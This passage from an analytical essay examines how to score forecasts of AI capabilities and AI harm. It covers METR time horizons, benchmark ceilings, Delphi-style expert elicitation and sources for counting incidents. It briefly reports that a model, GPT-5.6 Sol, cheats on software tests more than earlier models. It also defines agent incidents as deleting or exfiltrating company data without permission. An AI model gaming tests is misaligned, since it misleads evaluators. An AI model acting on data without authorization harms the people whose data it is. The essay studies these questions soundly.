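| Treatment of cheating | Horizon in hours | 6 to 48, ordinary | 24 to 400, ordinary | 6 to 48, logarithmic | 24 to 400, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 | 42 | 630 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
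| Discarded | 71 | 502 | 376 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Success | over 270 | at least 4,482 | at least 376 | at least 36.6 | at least 2.8 |

On either scale, the winner therefore depends on how the organiser treats cheating. The logarithmic scale reduces the largest differences but does not settle the dispute. An organiser who made that choice after seeing the forecasts could choose the winner.

The question writer can name METR's standard method in advance, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The forecast then depends partly on how often the model will cheat and how much of the cheating METR will detect. METR believes the wording of its instructions can also affect the rate of cheating. Asking for two forecasts would be more informative, one of the time horizon under the standard method and one of the share of attempts that METR will mark as cheating.

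Even without cheating, METR's 95% confidence interval for the 11.3-hour figure runs from 5 to 40 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's interval for that earlier model as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Someone who had forecast 6 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5 would have missed the published figure, but METR's data could not rule out a true horizon within the forecast range. Organisers should tell forecasters that they are predicting the published estimate, so that they can allow for its measurement error.

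The source of the result may not be fully independent either. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions, but a company with such a right could in principle stop a result from being published.

### Ceilings and voided questions

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR could therefore give only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours".

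If an organiser voids a question when the result is too high for the test to measure, the score becomes improper, because a forecaster has no reason to consider the results that would void it. Suppose her honest 90% range for the horizon is 6 to 48 hours, with the logarithm of the horizon normally distributed. If the organiser voids every result above 16 hours, her best report is about 4.8 to 15.4 hours. That report would suggest that she thought a horizon of 20 hours unlikely, when she actually gave about a 40% chance to a horizon above 20 hours.

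Treating every horizon above 16 hours as 16 keeps the score proper, as capping incident counts does, but hides what forecasters expect beyond that point. The forecaster whose range was 6 to 48 would report 6 to 16 and score 10 under all three treatments of cheating. The forecaster whose range was 24 to 400 would report 16 to 16 and score 94 if cheating counted as failure and 0 otherwise. How cheating is treated still affects who wins, but it can no longer change either score by thousands of points.

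Some questions must be voided because nobody can measure the outcome. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework. The Manifold prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was to be voided if METR stopped publishing a comparable result. In an informal poll quoted there, METR's staff gave a similar question for the end of 2026 only about a 60% chance of a clear resolution. When voiding is this likely, forecasters should consider whether fast progress makes an unclear result more likely, which would bias the sample of questions that do resolve.

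Forecasts above a benchmark's ceiling can also show that forecasters did not check what was possible. Some respondents in the 2025 survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest attainable average. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, although the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems. An organiser who states such limits in the question can prevent careless errors without revealing the answer.

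### Changed tests and unclear questions

A benchmark can change while a forecast is open. METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, without any change in the model. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecast range of 2 to 3 hours for GPT-5 would have contained the old estimate but not the new one.

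The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has detailed rules for its FrontierMath question. If the problems change, the Institute will arrange a test on the version from April 2025. If that is impossible, it will decide the result with at least three experts from outside the panel. It may also adjust or reject a score if the model saw the problems during training. These rules define what forecasters are predicting, but the last one leaves the Institute considerable discretion.

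For questions without reliable data, the panel's members will estimate the true value on the resolution date. The organisers plan to reward these estimates by comparing them with other members' answers, possibly using reciprocal scoring. The original forecasters are then predicting what the panel will believe, and an error shared by all its members would also be in the outcome.

Asking about the panel's future opinions can also confuse readers. In one question, experts estimated what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the white paper presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake,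 according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The organisers also dropped a question on the use of AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

Even a forecaster who writes her own question may not know how to resolve it. Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided the prediction had failed, then found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed. A proper scoring rule can't correct for this because it takes the outcome as given.

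### What the records show about calibration and scoring rules

The clearest evidence of miscalibration comes from Steinhardt's forecasts, because they were full probability distributions and the results on MATH fell far outside what most forecasters expected. The 2022 tournament supports the view that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks over two to three years. The 2025 survey's medians were mostly accurate over one year. These results do not give a general coverage rate for experts' ranges on AI capabilities, and it would be a mistake to widen every new range by the amount some earlier forecasters missed.

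These records also do not show whether a scoring rule improves ranges, because the panel offers all its experts the same kind of accuracy prizes and so has no comparison group. Comparing it with the 2022 tournament would not help, because the questions, people and dates differ as well as the rewards. Murphy and colleagues cite the earlier randomised experiment by Karger and colleagues as evidence that proper scores improve accuracy, but that experiment used short-term questions and did not use a proper scoring rule for ranges.

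The Institute could run a better test within its own panel by randomly assigning half of the experts to a fixed payment and half to a payment based on the quantile loss, with the same average pay. Both groups would answer the same questions, so a surprise in AI progress would affect both and largely cancel out of the comparison. If the Institute also asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles, it could see whether the payment changed the ranges for extreme outcomes. The Institute would still need many different questions to show that the effect was not limited to one year or one kind of benchmark.

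## Estimates of AI incident and harm rates

A forecast of a benchmark score can eventually be checked against a result, but experts on AI harm usually estimate rates that nobody will ever observe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a method for making such estimates, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI and elsewhere published both papers in December 2025.

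### The risk model

The researchers describe each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method of attack. They chose nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. An attacker has to complete every step, such as entering the network and then moving between machines, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Experts estimate each of these chances assuming the previous step succeeded.

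The researchers first set baseline values for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then link each factor to a benchmark of hacking tasks, either Cybench or BountyBench, and pick five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts estimate what the factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI model that can reliably solve that task but no harder ones.

Murray and colleagues tested how well an outside reviewer would catch errors in the baseline by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. For example, they raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. He objected to all three false figures, but the researchers had warned him that some might be false, and he called one they had raised from 70% to 90% only "a little high". The test shows that one reviewer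 roughly agreed with the team, but both could be wrong.

### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

The experts' estimates come from the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in rounds and see each other's reasons in between. Its name stands for its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and gives a first estimate of every factor, with reasons.
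2. Discuss: the experts meet to compare their estimates, and a facilitator directs them to the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the researchers combine the second estimates.

For each estimate, the expert answers four questions, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, her best guess, and her confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. The protocol's designers intended this format to reduce overconfidence, as asking for each bound separately had done in earlier experiments.

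The format is awkward to score because the expert chooses her own confidence level. An honest 50% range has a better expected interval score than an honest 90% range, so she would always claim 50%, the minimum allowed. Multiplying each score by α/2, as the weighted interval score does, creates the opposite problem. At 100% confidence, α is zero and width carries no penalty, so she could get a perfect score with a very wide range. An organiser could keep the four questions as a warm-up, then ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles and score only those.

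Even with fixed quantiles, there would be no outcome to score them against. The "true value" in the fourth question is an average, such as the mean damage per successful attack, and Murray and colleagues state that the ranges do not describe how much individual attacks vary. If damage followed an exponential distribution with a known mean of $200,000, a 90% range for the next attack would still run from about $10,000 to $600,000. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme attacks cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

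### Estimates from nine experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated only one of the scenarios, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, even this scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement on quantities also grew with the AI's assumed capability. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

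Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts with unusual estimates gave wider ranges. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's average. These correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They say this does not measure calibration against ground truth, since all the experts might be far from the true value. It also can't detect general overprecision, because the correlations would stay the same if every expert made all her ranges ten times narrower.

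For the other eight scenarios, the researchers took estimates from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five fictional experts. They could compare the model with human experts on the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

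In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 raised the estimated damage. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, and Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the shape of the language model's ranges. For quantities, they calculate the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b of a fitted distribution:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

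Suppose the baseline damage has a most likely value of $1 million and a range of $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.4 million. If the language model raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $1.1 million. Overprecision can therefore reverse a study's conclusion. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

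### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the whole panel with language models. Five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, give estimates and reasons. Another instance of the model summarises these without naming anyone, and the personas then revise their estimates. This is faster and cheaper than a human Delphi study, which typically takes months.

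To test the personas' accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used AI agents' published success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, showed the personas the rest and asked them to estimate the missing one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the other agents' average success rate.

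These results show that the models can place an AI agent correctly among similar agents whose results they have just seen. Most of the useful information came from the agents' names. When the researchers removed the names and benchmark descriptions, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. The highest correlations also partly reflect easy distinctions. On BountyBench, agents fix vulnerabilities far more often than they find them, so predicting the average for each type of task alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

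None of this tests an estimate of how often criminals will succeed against real companies. Forecasters have no table of similar cases from which to fill in that rate. On one benchmark, the error was largest when the hidden agent outperformed all the others. Someone forecasting the effects of the next generation of AI is in the same situation.

The correlations also cover only the point estimates. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. Discussion made the personas look more certain than they should have been. In the ransomware scenario, it reduced the average gap between personas on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the gap between the two models only fell from 4.8 points to 4.4. Comparing different models is therefore a better way to judge uncertainty than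 comparing personas after discussion.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study with their own panels. The table gives the final median estimates for the most capable AI in the study. The last column is the product of the medians, which only roughly estimates the total.

| Source of estimate | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
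| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Most of the two models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but the models' implied numbers of attacks differ by a factor of almost 19. Both models' outputs included similar reasons, such as pressure from law enforcement and a limited supply of victims, so the reasons do not help to choose between the two estimates.

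Another disagreement came from an ambiguous question about the mean ransom. The experts' worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The discussion made the error worse in the Opus panel, where the one persona that had read the question as the humans did lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 to move closer to the group. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clearer, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

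### Calibration as an open problem

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists well-calibrated estimates among the field's unsolved problems. Experts struggle to make informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on, and data on AI harm are sparse and unreliable. Researchers could test a risk model on past years, but damage figures differ so widely between sources that a model might pass against one and fail against another. It is also becoming harder to establish a baseline for how often attacks would succeed without AI, as attackers routinely use it.

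The range for yearly damage also depends on how the factors move together, so calibrating each factor separately, even perfectly, would not be enough. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume none are. Suppose an expert's 90% range for each of the four main factors runs from a third of her best guess to three times it, and her beliefs are normal on a logarithmic scale. If the factors are independent, her 90% range for yearly damage runs from a ninth of her best guess to nine times it. If they all rise and fall together, it runs from 1/81 of her best guess to 81 times it.

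Murray and colleagues suggest registering predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. This is a promising way to test experts, because they could forecast a range for the measured difference, and the interval score could be applied directly to the result within months. However, this would only test their forecasts about single steps of an attack, not about how many groups attempt one or how much damage they do.

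They also mention that one of their models implies a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for security companies to notice. This is the closest thing in these studies to a published forecast of incident counts, but it has no numerical range or date. Criminal methods are also changing as AI capabilities change, so a rise in attacks would not show that AI had caused it.

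### Sources for counting incidents

To score a forecast of incident counts, an organiser needs a source for the outcome. Any such source records

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported,

where exposure is the amount of AI use that could lead to an incident. By Stanford HAI's figures, the AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If AI use doubled over that time and the share reported stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22%. If the share reported also rose by a quarter, they fell by 38%. If neither changed, they rose by 55%. A forecaster could predict the count perfectly without knowing whether AI was becoming safer.

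Public databases are the easiest source to use, but their totals depend on how they collect incidents, and they include no measure of exposure by which to divide the count to get a rate. Jackson and colleagues add that entries often don't show which AI tools or capabilities contributed to an incident. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out the role of AI even when other sources confirm it. Murray and colleagues point out that cyberattackers publish little about their failures, and that victims can report only the attacks they detect and may keep quiet about those to protect their reputations.

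Mandatory reports could be more complete. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and a legal definition should be more stable than an editor's judgment. But a developer may not know what people do with its model, especially if they run it on their own computers. The count will also jump whenever a law starts to cover more companies, even if nothing else changes. A regulator could supply the missing denominator for incident rates by requiring companies to report how much people use their systems.

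California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such events are probably too rare for yearly ranges to separate experts with different beliefs. A lower threshold would produce more useful counts, but companies would have more borderline cases to argue about, and forecasters who work for those companies would have some influence over the outcome.

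Insurance claims data have the best denominator, because an insurer knows how many policies it has sold and how long each has been in force. If claims rise from 40 on 10,000 one-year policies to 60 on 20,000, the count grows by half but the rate falls from 4 to 3 per 1,000. Policyholders also have a financial reason to report their losses. However, a ransomware policy covers the damage whether or not the attacker used AI, so the insurer may never find out if AI was involved. Claims leave out uninsured companies, losses too small to claim and anything the policy excludes. They can also take years to settle. If insurers start to demand better security from their customers, claims may fall while attacks on everyone else increase.

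Mandatory reports with usage figures would be the best of these sources for most forecasts, with insurance claims as a check on financial losses. Public databases are better suited to forecasts of what the public will hear about.

### A question for next year

Suppose an organiser wants a forecast of harm from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He recruits 200 companies and asks for the 5% and 95% quantiles of the number of incidents they will report per 10 million agent tasks in 2027. He settles the details in advance:

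- An incident is any case in which an agent deletes company data, or sends it outside the company, without permission.
- Exposure is the number of tasks that the companies' agents start during 2027, according to automatic logs.
- The source is a register kept by an outside auditor, who applies the same definition to every report.
- The cut-off date is June 30, 2028, which leaves six months for late reports. Later corrections do not count.

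The organiser divides the number of reported incidents by the number of tasks, so 48 incidents in 15 million tasks would count as 32 per 10 million. He therefore does not have to void the question if the companies use their agents more or less than expected.

One forecaster gives a range of 20 to 45 and another gives 10 to 80. The table shows their interval scores for two possible outcomes, where lower is better.

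| Incidents reported per 10 million tasks | Score of 20 to 45 | Score of 10 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 | 70 |
| 48 | 25 + 20 × 3 = 85 | 70 |

The narrower range scores much better in the first case and worse in the second, even though the agents may have caused the same harm in both. If there were 80 incidents per 10 million tasks, the companies would report 32 if they disclosed 40% of them and 48 if they disclosed 60%. The score is still proper because both forecasters knew they were predicting reported incidents, but it partly measures how well they predicted how much the companies would disclose.

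The design therefore leaves unreported incidents unmeasured, and finding them is expensive. If the auditor checked a random 1% of 10 million tasks, he would expect to find fewer than one of the 80 incidents. He could instead compare the register with a second source, such as complaints from customers. If the companies report 32 incidents, customers report 20 and eight appear in both lists, the estimated total is

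32 × 20/8 = 80.

This assumes that an incident in one list is no more likely than any other to appear in the second, but serious incidents are likely to appear in both. If the overlap were 16 instead of eight, the estimate would fall to 40, which would be half the true number if that were still 80. Neither list would include incidents that nobody noticed.

The count also gives a lost spreadsheet the same weight as the leak of a million medical records. The organiser could add a question about the total cost of the incidents, with its own source and cut-off date. But one year of data from 200 companies would be very weak evidence about a disaster that happens once in several decades, or about harm from AI systems that those companies do not use.
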